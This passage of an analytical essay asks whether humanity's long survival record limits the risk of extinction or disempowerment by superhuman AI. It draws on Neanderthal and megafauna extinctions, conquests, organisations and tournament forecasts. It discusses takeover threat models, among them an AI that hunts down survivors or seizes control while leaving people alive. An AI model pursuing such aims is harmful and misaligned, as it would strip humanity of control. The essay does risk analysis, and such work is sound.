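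This weighting changes the *trial definition*, the amount of time or effort that counts as one attempt. Davidson also tries definitions that don't use calendar time. One counts each 1% increase in the total years of work done by AI researchers as a trial, and another counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. His central forecasts for 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. The last two are higher because he expected researchers' work and computing power to grow quickly. If trials are units of AI research, prehistory contains no trials, however long it lasted.

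On the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a commenter says a "first trial" isn't well defined enough to have a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. Another reader replies that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the cases used to choose it, and much less on the model of repeated trials. If the first commenter is right, counting centuries of survival as trials has the same problem, because a century is no more natural a unit of invention than a year.

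Davidson's overall forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. It is now out of date, because he deliberately left out how capable AI systems were, and they have since progressed from writing short passages of text to doing programming and research work that takes skilled people hours. But the effect of the start-time does not depend on whether the forecast is current.

In any case, his method estimates the arrival rate r, not the loss probability q. For q, each trial would be an exposure to the hazard. There have been no exposures, so n would be zero for any start-time, and the formula would give the first-trial probability unchanged.

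### Hazards that were present all along

Superhuman agents could arrive in two ways, and it helps to split the arrival rate accordingly:

r = r_s + r_b.

Here r_s is the rate at which rival intelligences appear spontaneously, for example by evolving on Earth or coming from elsewhere in the universe, and r_b is the rate at which people build them.

Centuries without AI research count as trials of spontaneous appearance, which would not have needed anyone's help. If no such rival has appeared in 300,000 years, the looser of the 2019 tests limits r_s to 1 in 130,000 a year. Only the 70 years since 1956 count for r_b, so the same test allows a rate of up to 3.3% a year, more than 4,000 times higher. That limit assumes that the chance of success has stayed constant while the research has grown.

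The full record also counts against unknown natural hazards, because people can be exposed to a hazard without knowing about it. Astronomers discovered gamma-ray bursts, brief and enormously powerful flashes of radiation from space, only in the late 1960s, but whatever danger they pose was there throughout prehistory. If astronomers discovered another natural hazard tomorrow, our survival would be overwhelming evidence against a claim that it had always had a 1% chance per century of wiping us out. For hazards like these, the any-cause argument works as its defenders intend.

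## Has humanity ever faced a more capable non-human agent?

The survival record provides no evidence about the loss probability q only if the number of exposures, E, is zero. So it matters whether anything before modern AI resembled a superhuman agent closely enough to count as an exposure.

Such a rival would have to meet four criteria. It would have to be non-human, because people remain in control when one group of people defeats another. It would have to be more capable than humans overall, not just stronger or deadlier. Its goals would have to conflict with ours, because a rival with nothing to gain at our expense does not test our defences. It would also need a real chance of winning, which a rival confined to one valley would not have.

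### Neanderthals as our rivals

The best-documented candidates are the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* reached Europe from Africa more than 45,000 years ago. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, put the overlap there at 5,000 years or more, while Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* gives 2,600 to 7,000 years. The two also interbred. People outside sub-Saharan Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, and the share ranges from 1% to 4% between individuals.

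There is little evidence that *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals fought. Archaeologists have found a Neanderthal in France with a skull fracture from a sharp implement and another in Iraq with a partly healed stab wound, but according to Live Science, nobody can tell whether *Homo sapiens* or other Neanderthals caused the injuries. In some places the two populations may hardly have met. A team led by Yaping Shao of the University of Cologne simulated their movements in Spain and Portugal, and the magazine Archaeology reports that the two populations never met in most of the runs.

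Some early groups of *Homo sapiens* in Europe disappeared. Sümer and colleagues studied remains of people who lived about 45,000 years ago in what are now Germany and Czechia. These people belonged to a single population of around 300, and later people show no trace of descent from it. Nobody has shown that Neanderthals were responsible.

For our species, the encounter with Neanderthals fails at least two of the criteria. No evidence suggests that Neanderthals were more capable overall, and they could not have defeated our species because it also lived throughout Africa, where there were no Neanderthals. They were also non-human only in the narrow sense that they were not *Homo sapiens*.

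### Did competition end the Neanderthals?

From the other side, the same encounter looks more like exposure to a more capable agent, and it ended in a loss. That reading depends on whether we contributed much to the loss.

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate the effect of competition from that of climate. They combined dated archaeological sites with simulations of past climates to work out which conditions each population could live in. They then mapped where the conditions that Neanderthals had occupied during a very cold phase, from 40,200 to 38,600 years ago, existed in the milder phase that followed. Based on this map, Neanderthals should have been able to spread, but their sites retreated to the Mediterranean while those of *Homo sapiens* spread over most of central and southern Europe. Banks and his colleagues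 concluded that competition caused the retreat and then the extinction.

Their evidence for the milder phase comes from only five Neanderthal sites, and the dates are disputed. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates the probable end of the Neanderthals to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, before the milder phase began, but Live Science reports that small groups still lived in southern Spain 37,000 years ago.

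Climate history gives some independent support for the idea that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates how much territory had a suitable climate over time. The area was about as small 153,000 and 270,000 years ago as when the Neanderthals vanished, and they survived both of those earlier periods. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* is one obvious difference, though the study also finds that the climate may have contributed a good deal to the extinction.

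Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026) put both factors into one model in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. They simulated groups of both species moving, breeding and dying across Europe as the food supply changed. According to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026), Neanderthals survived in 98% of the runs where the *Homo sapiens* population stayed small, even when the environment changed severely. Extinction became much more likely when that population grew and spread. Neanderthal bands usually moved back into abandoned territory after a cold spell, but in the model the presence of *Homo sapiens* made this harder.

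In these simulations, *Homo sapiens* needed no selective advantage to have this effect. Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) reports that the newcomers could reach population densities about 25% higher than the Neanderthals', a modest lead. If the model is right, the Neanderthals may have lost to a rival that was more numerous and better placed but not much cleverer. That makes their disappearance a weaker example of defeat by a more capable agent, although it shows that a rival can displace a population without planning to.

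Specialists still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition with *Homo sapiens* 2.40. The highest-rated single cause was the Neanderthals' small population, at 4.44.

Slow genetic decay, one of the demographic explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction, has since become less likely. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly the last 12,000 years of the species. It found no sign of the mating between close relatives seen in Neanderthals from Siberia, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. These findings are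 not evidence against small population size as a cause. A small population is also easier for a competitor to displace, so demography and competition may both have contributed.

Neanderthals would plausibly have lasted longer without modern humans, but most of the support for this comes from models, and none of it establishes that superior ability decided the outcome.

### Two million years of *Homo*

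The tightest of the 2019 bounds, 1 in 870,000 a year, comes from counting the whole 2-million-year history of the genus *Homo* as survival. But six of the seven *Homo* species listed in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) are extinct.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bound with the lifespans of hominins, the group that includes *Homo* and its earlier upright relatives. The median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If extinction risk is constant, a median of 620,000 years implies a rate of 1 in 890,000 a year, almost the same as the bound. A typical species lasted less than half as long as the 2-million-year record of *Homo*, which shows only that at least one branch of the genus was alive at every point.

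Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors, citing Banks and colleagues, note that our own lineage probably drove some other lineages of the genus *Homo* to extinction. If "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, its survival record is about 300,000 years long and contains no exposures to a more capable rival. Counting the whole genus extends the record to 2 million years but adds at least one probable loss to a competitor.

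It is unclear how many of the six extinctions were losses of this kind. Van Holstein and Foley found that extinctions in *Homo* were less frequent when more species were alive, a pattern they describe as exceedingly rare in any form of life. The opposite would be expected if these species had mostly died out by crowding one another. They still think competition mattered, because it may have pushed successive species of *Homo* into new territory. Climate was also involved in several cases. Zimmer's *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens’ Cousins Extinct* describes research linking sharp falls in temperature to the extinction of three species, including Neanderthals.

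The Neanderthals may therefore be the only reasonably well-supported case within the genus of a encounter with a more capable agent, though there are many more cases of other animals encountering humans. Under Laplace's rule of succession, one exposure that ended in a loss would put the chance of losing the next at 2 in 3. This figure is unreliable because it comes from one disputed case, but it is much less reassuring than the 2-million-year record seems.

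### States, armies and corporations

A critic of the zero-exposure premise could point to organisations, a much larger set of candidates. Organisations routinely build airliners and run national censuses, which no individual could do alone. They outlive their members and keep records that no single person has read. Their goals, such as territory or revenue, can diverge from what most of their members want, and some organisations have done enormous harm to the people they governed or employed. If organisations count as superhuman agents, humanity has lived among thousands of them since the first states formed some 5,000 years ago.

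In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for reference classes that could inform a forecast about superhuman AI. One is the power of governments and corporations, since organised people are in some sense superintelligent compared with individuals. He estimates the share of resources such organisations control, using measures like government spending as a share of the economy and corporate assets as a share of all assets. His estimates run from 4.7% to 50%, with a weighted average of 20%. He calls the exercise rough, and he chose the weights by intuition.

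On this view humanity's record is mixed. People have restrained many organisations through courts, elections, strikes and competition from rivals, but some organisations have enslaved whole populations. Still, no state or company has taken lasting control of humanity's future. If 10,000 organisations each counted as one full exposure without a loss, the rule of three would put the upper bound on q at 0.03%, low enough to justify considerable confidence.

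Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for doubting the comparison between organisations and superhuman AI. It is hard to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to the people in it, and organisations may be less or more intelligent than superhuman AI. The first difficulty arises because organisations consist of people and cannot act without them. A general who orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and soldiers sometimes refuse. A tyrant can die, lose the loyalty of the police or fall out with the generals. An artificial agent that could do its own work would not have these weaknesses, so we may have survived organisations because of a dependence on people that such an agent would lack.

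Organisations also fail the test of capability, because a superhuman agent has to be more capable than organised humanity, and states are a large part of organised humanity. Even the strongest state in history has faced other states that could resist it together.

The number of trials is also much smaller than it looks, because nearly all the companies and governments that ever existed had no chance of ruling the world. If ten empires or alliances had a real chance, the upper bound on q would be 26%, not 0.03%, even if each counted as a full trial.

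### Conquest

Conquests come closer to what people fear from a superhuman agent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he and his allies had taken the Aztec capital. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Spanish ruled both regions for nearly three centuries.

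In the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, the two sides had conflicting goals, and the invaders plainly had a chance of winning. It is less clear that the invaders were more capable overall. Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers fought beside Cortés, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and the Incas had just come out of a civil war. Invaders with similar advantages did not always succeed. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept control of much of their land throughout the colonial period.

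Conquests clearly fail only the first criterion. The victors were people, so humanity as a whole did not lose control of its future, even though the Aztecs and Incas lost control of theirs. In the survival record, the sixteenth century is one more century without an extinction, but it would be perverse to count the fall of Mexico as a trial that humanity passed. If conquests deserve any weight as evidence about q, some of them have to count as losses.

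### Pathogens, predators and extraterrestrials

Large carnivores were a serious danger to early hominins. Van Holstein and Foley cite research suggesting that competition with them strongly affected where hominins lived, how they hunted and when they spread to new regions. But a lion is more capable than a person in only a few respects, such as strength and speed, and it cannot work out how to counter a new kind of spear.

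Pathogens have killed far more people. The Black Death alone killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. But a plague bacterium cannot plan or anticipate a quarantine, and its interests conflict with ours only in that it multiplies at our expense. Natural disease is already part of μ₀, the extinction rate from natural causes, which the survival record does limit. Counting epidemics again as exposures to superhuman agents would use the same evidence twice.

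Visitors from another planet would probably meet the first two criteria, because travelling between stars requires technology far beyond ours. As far as anyone knows, none has ever come, so extraterrestrials add nothing to E. Their absence is evidence only about how often rivals appear spontaneously.

### How much weight should a near miss get?

None of these candidates meets all four criteria, but it might seem too strict to give every one of them a weight of exactly zero. A compromise is to count each case as a fraction of an exposure. If n cases without a loss each have weight w, their likelihood is (1 − q)^(wn), and the 95% upper bound becomes

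q = 1 − 0.05^(1/(wn)).

Each case in the table has a weight of 1%. The numbers of cases are invented because there is no agreed way to count them. The table leaves out conquests because the formula applies only to cases without a loss.

| Candidate | Main criterion it fails | Number of cases | Equivalent exposures | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hominins, from our side | More capable overall | 5 | 0.05 | 100% |
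| Pathogens and predators | More capable overall | 100 | 1 | 95% |
| States, armies and corporations | Non-human | 10,000 | 100 | 3% |
| Extraterrestrials | A real chance to win (none has arrived) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Only organisations move the bound very far, because there are so many of them. Their bound also depends heavily on the weight. It falls to 0.3% at a weight of 10% and rises to 95% at a weight of 0.01%. Observation can't settle which weight is right, because there have been no contests with superhuman agents to compare with contests with organisations.

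Including conquests makes the result even less stable. Suppose 100 conquests count as losses and 10,000 organisations as survivals, each with a weight of 1%. This is equivalent to one loss in 101 exposures, and Laplace's rule gives a 1.9% chance of losing the next one. Someone else might give conquests a weight of 10%, because they were real struggles for control, and organisations a weight of 0.1%, because most never attempted anything similar. The same history is then equivalent to ten losses and ten survivals, and the chance is 50%.

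The 1% weight is also ambiguous. The formula treats each organisation as a hundredth of an independent test, so with a uniform prior, 10,000 of them lower the average estimate of q from 50% to about 1%. But the weight could instead mean a 1% chance that organisations are fully comparable with superhuman agents and a 99% chance that they are irrelevant. In that case the estimate falls only to 49.5%, provided the organisations' record is equally probable either way.

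The second meaning fits the case better, because the main doubt about organisations, that they depend on people, applies to all 10,000 at once. Adding more organisations therefore doesn't reduce it. Someone who put q at 10% before considering the organisations would end up at about 9.9%.

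## How did other species fare on first meeting a more capable competitor?

Humanity's own past contains no clear exposure to a superhuman agent, and specialists still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. But many other species have met a far more capable competitor in humans. These species had typically existed for hundreds of thousands or millions of years before they met us. If a long survival record is good evidence of safety from every kind of hazard, they should have survived our arrival about as well as they had survived earlier hazards.

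*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher, gives a baseline rate, estimated from fossils, of about one extinction per million species per year. At that rate, roughly 4% of species would die out in 40,000 years. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, half of the world's mammal species heavier than 44 kg died out, according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*.

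### The large mammals

These losses varied greatly between continents. In the table, the shares of genera lost come from the research website Our World in Data. The other figures come from *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) and a review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). The species counts cover mammals of 10 kg or more over a longer period, and a species that vanished from two continents counts in both.

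| Continent | First arrival of people | Main period of losses | Large mammal genera lost | Species lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Humans evolved there | Spread over a long period | 21% | 18 |
| Eurasia | Earlier human species, long before *Homo sapiens* | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | 35% | 38 in Asia, 19 in Europe |
| Australia | 72,000 to 44,000 years ago | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | 88% | 26 |
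| North America | Disputed, at least 15,000 years ago | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | 72% | 43 |
| South America | About 15,000 years ago | As in North America | 83% | 62 |

The climate also changed greatly in this period, and scientists have argued for over 200 years about what caused the extinctions. Sandom and his co-authors compared human history and climate change as explanations across 229 countries and regions. They sorted these into places where hominins evolved, places where earlier kinds of human lived before *Homo sapiens*, and places where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. This history accounted for 64% of the variation in losses. The best model based on changes in temperature and rainfall accounted for 20%, and climate had a visible effect only in Eurasia. No part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while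 Uruguay lost 78%.

Svenning and colleagues find little evidence that climate played a major role in the extinctions. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, yet large animals did not die out disproportionately in them. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America continuously for 16 million years before they vanished. In Australia, spores of fungi that grow on dung suggest that large herbivores declined steeply about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. Svenning also co-wrote the 2014 study, so the two papers are not independent.

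Other researchers give climate a larger role. The essay on catastrophes follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who thought that a mass extinction of large mammals would have been highly unlikely without humans, but that climate affected its timing and perhaps its size. For Australia as a whole, Saltré (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, rejected climate as the main cause. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* links the losses in the southeast to both climate and humans. Archaeologists have not yet found a site in Australia or New Guinea where people killed these animals. The dispute was still active in 2025, when Stewart, Peters and colleagues reviewed it systematically in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*.

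If climate caused nearly all the losses, we can learn little from them about meeting a new competitor. But if people and climate together caused them, as Koch and Barnosky believed, the comparison still works, because the large mammals had survived many changes of climate and humans were the new factor.

Most of these extinctions were slow, and a species could live alongside humans for hundreds of generations before dying out. Saltré estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. In South America, sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years.

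### Moa and other island birds

On islands, climate is a much less plausible explanation, because the losses happened at different times and tended to follow human settlement. Svenning and colleagues date them to about 3,000 years ago in New Caledonia, 1,000 in Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand.

New Zealand's moa were flightless birds, the largest of which weighed over 200 kg. Fossils show that their ancestors lived there at least 16 million years ago. Polynesian settlers, the first people to reach the islands, arrived in the late thirteenth century and hunted moa heavily. All nine species had probably died out by about 1450.

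If someone in 1250 had applied the 2019 method to moa, using the 0.1 likelihood bound, the group's 16-million-year record would have given an upper bound on extinction risk of 1 in 6.9 million a year, or about 0.003% over the next two centuries. Each species was younger than the group, but even for a species only a million years old, the two-century bound would have been about 0.05%. The calculation would have been correct for the hazards that moa had already faced, but useless for estimating the risk from the people who were about to arrive by canoe.

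Many other island birds had the same fate. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, estimate that 1,430 bird species, about one in nine, have died out in the last 126,000 years. They think human activity contributed to almost all of these losses, 61% of which were in the Pacific. The extinction rate peaked at about 80 times its natural level around 1300, when people were settling New Zealand and other eastern Pacific islands.

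More than half of the 1,430 species are inferred statistically, because nobody has found their remains. Cooke and his co-authors modelled how the number of known fossil extinctions on 69 island groups depends on local conditions and on how thoroughly scientists have searched. They then estimated how many would be known on each if scientists had searched it as thoroughly as New Zealand. Duncan, Boyer and Blackburn (2013) adapted the method ecologists use to estimate animal numbers by catching, marking and recapturing them. They estimated that the Pacific lost 983 species of non-perching land birds alone (range 731 to 1,332). Cooke's estimate for all Pacific birds is 875 (773 to 973). The totals are uncertain, but the low end of both ranges is above 700 species.

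### Animals that had never met a hunter

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives two reasons why most predators do not wipe out their prey. Prey evolve better defences as predators evolve better ways of catching them, and if prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator is therefore likely to cause an extinction only if it enters a place where the prey have not adapted to it and has other food to live on while the prey run out. People arriving on a new continent or island met both conditions.

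Biologists call the lack of suitable defences *prey naivety*. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835, the birds were so unafraid that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Moa had lived with one large predator, Haast's eagle, which attacked from the air, so they were unprepared for people with spears and dogs.

African mammals were not naive in this way. The usual explanation for Africa's lighter losses is that its mammals had lived among hominins for millions of years and had time to adapt as hominins slowly became better hunters. Svenning and colleagues say it is unclear how they adapted, though some animals that people hunt today have become smaller and breed faster.

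Another possibility is that Africa's most vulnerable species had already died out. Sub-Saharan Africa lost its sabre-toothed cats more than 700,000 years ago, and the largest tortoises disappeared there before they did elsewhere. Cooke and colleagues describe a similar pattern on islands, where extinctions slowed once only the more resilient birds remained. Disease may also have kept human numbers lower in Africa, where parasites had evolved alongside hominins.

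If African animals adapted to human hunters, or if the vulnerable species died out early, the survivors' records were evidence of how well they could withstand people. An antelope species that had lived near hominin hunters for a million years had survived many encounters with them, while a giant kangaroo species of the same age in Australia had no such history when people arrived. Most of the hunters the antelope had survived, however, were less capable than later ones. If African animals survived mainly because disease kept hunters few, the antelope's record is weaker evidence of its own resilience.

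A forecast made 80,000 years ago from the ages of large mammal species alone would have been the same for the antelope and the kangaroo. Africa went on to lose 21% of its large mammal genera, while Australia lost 88%. The forecast would have been much better if it had also considered which animals had lived among hominins. The length of a species' survival record was a poor guide to the outcome of its first exposure to people, and would have been just as poor a guide if people had turned out to be harmless. Many mice and sparrows also had long records when people arrived, and they are still here.

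### From lost species to a probability

Freitas-Groff used this history to make a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. He based it on the share of other species that die out when a newly capable species appears. His estimates for the first fifty years after such an AI appears range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%.

The 67% is the share of large mammal genera that died out after humans arrived. The zero is the effect on island birds of introducing one plant-eating mammal species. Most of the estimates in between come from dividing the human figures. Freitas-Groff reasons that other apes and monkeys are intelligent too but, as far as he knows, have not driven any species extinct. He divides the human figure by eight, the number of great ape species, to get the effect of an average great ape, and by 450 to get that of an average primate.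 When he counts genera instead of species, he divides by 4 and 72.

| Animals affected | Share lost to humans | Per great ape species or genus | Per primate species or genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammal genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Large mammal species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| All mammal species (projected for the next century) | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

He then averages the estimates, starting from equal weights. He gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another, and sometimes more to those whose intuitive case he finds strong. He also allows for the possibility that an AI would take as long as a biological species to have its effect, and so would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. Without a time limit, the average rises to 8.91%. The decimals mean little, since another part of the same document gives the fifty-year average as 8.24%.

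The result depends mostly on how much weight the divided figures get. The simple average of his four figures for humans alone (the three in the table and one for large and medium-sized mammals) is 42%. For the average primate, it is about 0.3%. His 6.69% is a compromise between the two and describes neither case.

There is a good reason not to divide at all when estimating the loss probability q, because a superhuman agent would be more capable than its rivals, as humans are and gibbons are not. Leaving out the gibbons would greatly raise the estimate. However, the figures for humans are high largely because they concern large mammals. Cooke et al. estimate about 12% for all birds, and the figure would be lower still for insects. Choosing among these numbers requires deciding which animals humans most resemble, and the survival record does not settle that.

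### Are humans in the same position?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to explain why machines more intelligent than people might be dangerous. He calls the difficulty of keeping control over such machines the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mainly on what people do. Some of the worried forecasters in the 2023 debate relied on a similar comparison.

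Gorillas are not extinct, so a count of extinctions would list them among the successes. The wild ancestors of cattle have died out, while their domesticated descendants number more than a billion and have almost no control over how they live. Both cases are closer to disempowerment than to extinction. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 surviving species of large mammals and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total number of large mammals has fallen by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years.

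Still, greater intelligence does not always bring this kind of power. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Most species also survived the arrival of humans. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, notes that the losses of this period were far smaller than those of the greatest mass extinctions, one of which eliminated an estimated 90% of species. On the continents, the animals that died out were mainly large ones, which tend to breed slowly, while on islands smaller ones died out too. Humans are large and breed slowly, but there are over eight billion of us, we live on every continent and we can eat almost anything.

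These advantages may protect us less than they seem to. Many of the extinct mammals were also generalists that could live in several climates and on varied diets, and Sandom and colleagues cite research showing that North American species with small ranges were not hit disproportionately. People can recognise a new danger and warn one another within days, whereas an animal species may need many generations to evolve a fear of hunters. This is a better reason to expect a different outcome, though whether people would be fast enough depends on the agent.

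In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to comparing AI with a more capable species, arguing that superior intelligence does not decide whether one species destroys another. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which may have helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. Many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. They say that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI.

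Richards and his co-authors are right that the animal cases do not isolate the effect of intelligence. Rats helped to destroy island birds without being especially clever, and people also brought fire, dogs and new diseases. But intelligence did affect how people hunted. The essay on catastrophes attributes our effect on other species to our tools and our ability to coordinate and to live on many kinds of food. If Richards and his co-authors are right about plants and rats, a competitor can be dangerous without superior intelligence, but it does not follow that a more intelligent one is safe.

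Richards and colleagues' best argument is that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and networks, so an intelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. This fits what biologists know about predators, which usually decline when they run out of the prey they depend on. Moa hunters, by contrast, could live on fish, seals and crops after the moa were gone. But the researchers accept that the protection would end if machines could do all the mining, manufacturing and maintenance themselves. They expect this to take a long time, with many opportunities for people to intervene. An agent that needed us could also take away our control without killing us, as farmers do with cattle.

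Finally, no animal species built its competitor. The ancestors of gorillas were also our ancestors, but they didn't choose what their descendants would want. People can choose how to train an AI system, test it before they release it, and decide what it is allowed to do. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason his estimates may be too high, although he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI might far exceed human intelligence in absolute terms. The history of the moa provides no evidence about how well people can control the AI systems they build.

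## Can the record bear on AI indirectly?

The survival record contains no exposures to a superhuman agent, so it can't directly test the loss probability q, but it might still be indirect evidence. Humanity has survived ice ages, huge eruptions and many epidemics, which suggests that people are hard to wipe out. If qualities such as a varied diet and a willingness to help one another protected us from natural hazards, they may also protect us somewhat from a superhuman agent.

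This is a better argument than counting uneventful centuries as trials, because it starts from the premise that E is zero. Its strength depends on how similar surviving natural hazards is to winning a contest against a superhuman agent.

### A model of the resilience argument

Suppose humanity is either robust or fragile, and each is equally likely at the start. A robust species would have had a 90% chance of surviving the natural hazards of the past, and a fragile one a 30% chance. By Bayes's rule,

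P(robust | survival) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Suppose also that q is 10% for a robust species and 20% for a fragile one. Before anyone considers the record, the estimate of q is the average of the two, 15%. Afterwards it is

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%.

In this example, whose inputs are all invented, the record lowers q by a sixth even though it contains no exposure to superhuman artificial agents. The fall in q is the rise in confidence that we are robust (25 percentage points) multiplied by the difference that robustness makes to q (10 percentage points). The argument therefore needs the record to raise our confidence that we are robust, and it needs robustness to lower q.

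A long record can supply only the first of these. A fragile species with an extinction rate of 1 in 50,000 a year would have had about a 0.25% chance of lasting 300,000 years. Using that figure instead of 30% raises confidence that the species is robust to 99.7%. But q falls only to 10.03%, because it cannot go below the value assumed for a robust species.

| q if robust | q if fragile | Estimate before the record | Estimate at 75% robust | Estimate if certainly robust |
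|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 5.75% | 1% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the last row, robustness against natural hazards makes no difference to a contest with a superhuman agent, so the record has no effect on q. In the middle row, the record has a large effect on q, but only because of the assumption that robust species nearly always win such contests. That assumption needs support from outside the record.

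An estimate can also count the same evidence twice. We know from censuses and maps how numerous and widespread people are today. For most of the past 300,000 years there were far fewer people, and nearly all of them lived in Africa, so their survival is not evidence of how well large numbers and wide dispersal protect a species. Someone whose first estimate of q already allows for today's population should lower it only for qualities our ancestors shared with us, such as a varied diet and a readiness to cooperate.

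Ingenuity is one of those shared qualities, and it may also allow people to build a superhuman agent. It could lower q and raise the arrival rate r, in which case the overall risk rq might rise or fall.

### Hazards that do not search for survivors

Dispersal is very effective against a disaster that strikes once and moves on. If a disaster has a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 isolated communities, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Eruptions and plagues are roughly like this. Volcanic ash does not follow the people who escape it, and an infection tends to die out where there are too few people to pass it on.

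An agent that wanted everyone dead could go back for the survivors. If it made three attempts on each community, each with a 99% chance of success, a given community would have a one in a million chance of surviving. The chance that any of the 1,000 survived would be about 0.1%.

This calculation favors the agent, because the people who survive a first attempt may be the best hidden, and the agent would need a reason to keep looking for them. Participants made similar points in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Institute, lists their main arguments. Some thought that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions who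 live in very remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. It could also kill people without looking for them, for instance by using up resources they need or by cooling the Earth to suit itself, and living far from a city would not protect them from that.

The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts, who worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. They gave separate forecasts for a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for extinction, meaning a population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for the period to 2100, except that the figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe.

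| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The shares are rough, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give any actual person's view, but the differences are large. Superforecasters' figures imply that about 1 in 560 natural pandemics on this scale would cause human extinction, compared with more than 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The AI experts' figures imply 1 in 4 for AI catastrophes. Scott Alexander suggests a reason on Astral Codex Ten. People in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon, but an AI "can deliberately hunt down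 survivors".

The superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction from AI at nearly 90 times the risk from non-anthropogenic causes, and at about three times the 2019 model's 0.12% upper bound on the risk of natural extinction in a century. They were much less worried about AI than the experts were, but they did not treat the natural record as a limit on AI risk.

### Survival without control

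The resilience argument is also weak because people can survive without staying in control. Suppose q is 15%, made up of a 5% chance that an agent kills everyone and a 10% chance that it takes control and leaves people alive. If people were so resilient that no agent could kill them all, the chance of extinction would fall to zero. But in the 5% of cases where the agent would have killed everyone, it would still take control, so q would remain 15%.

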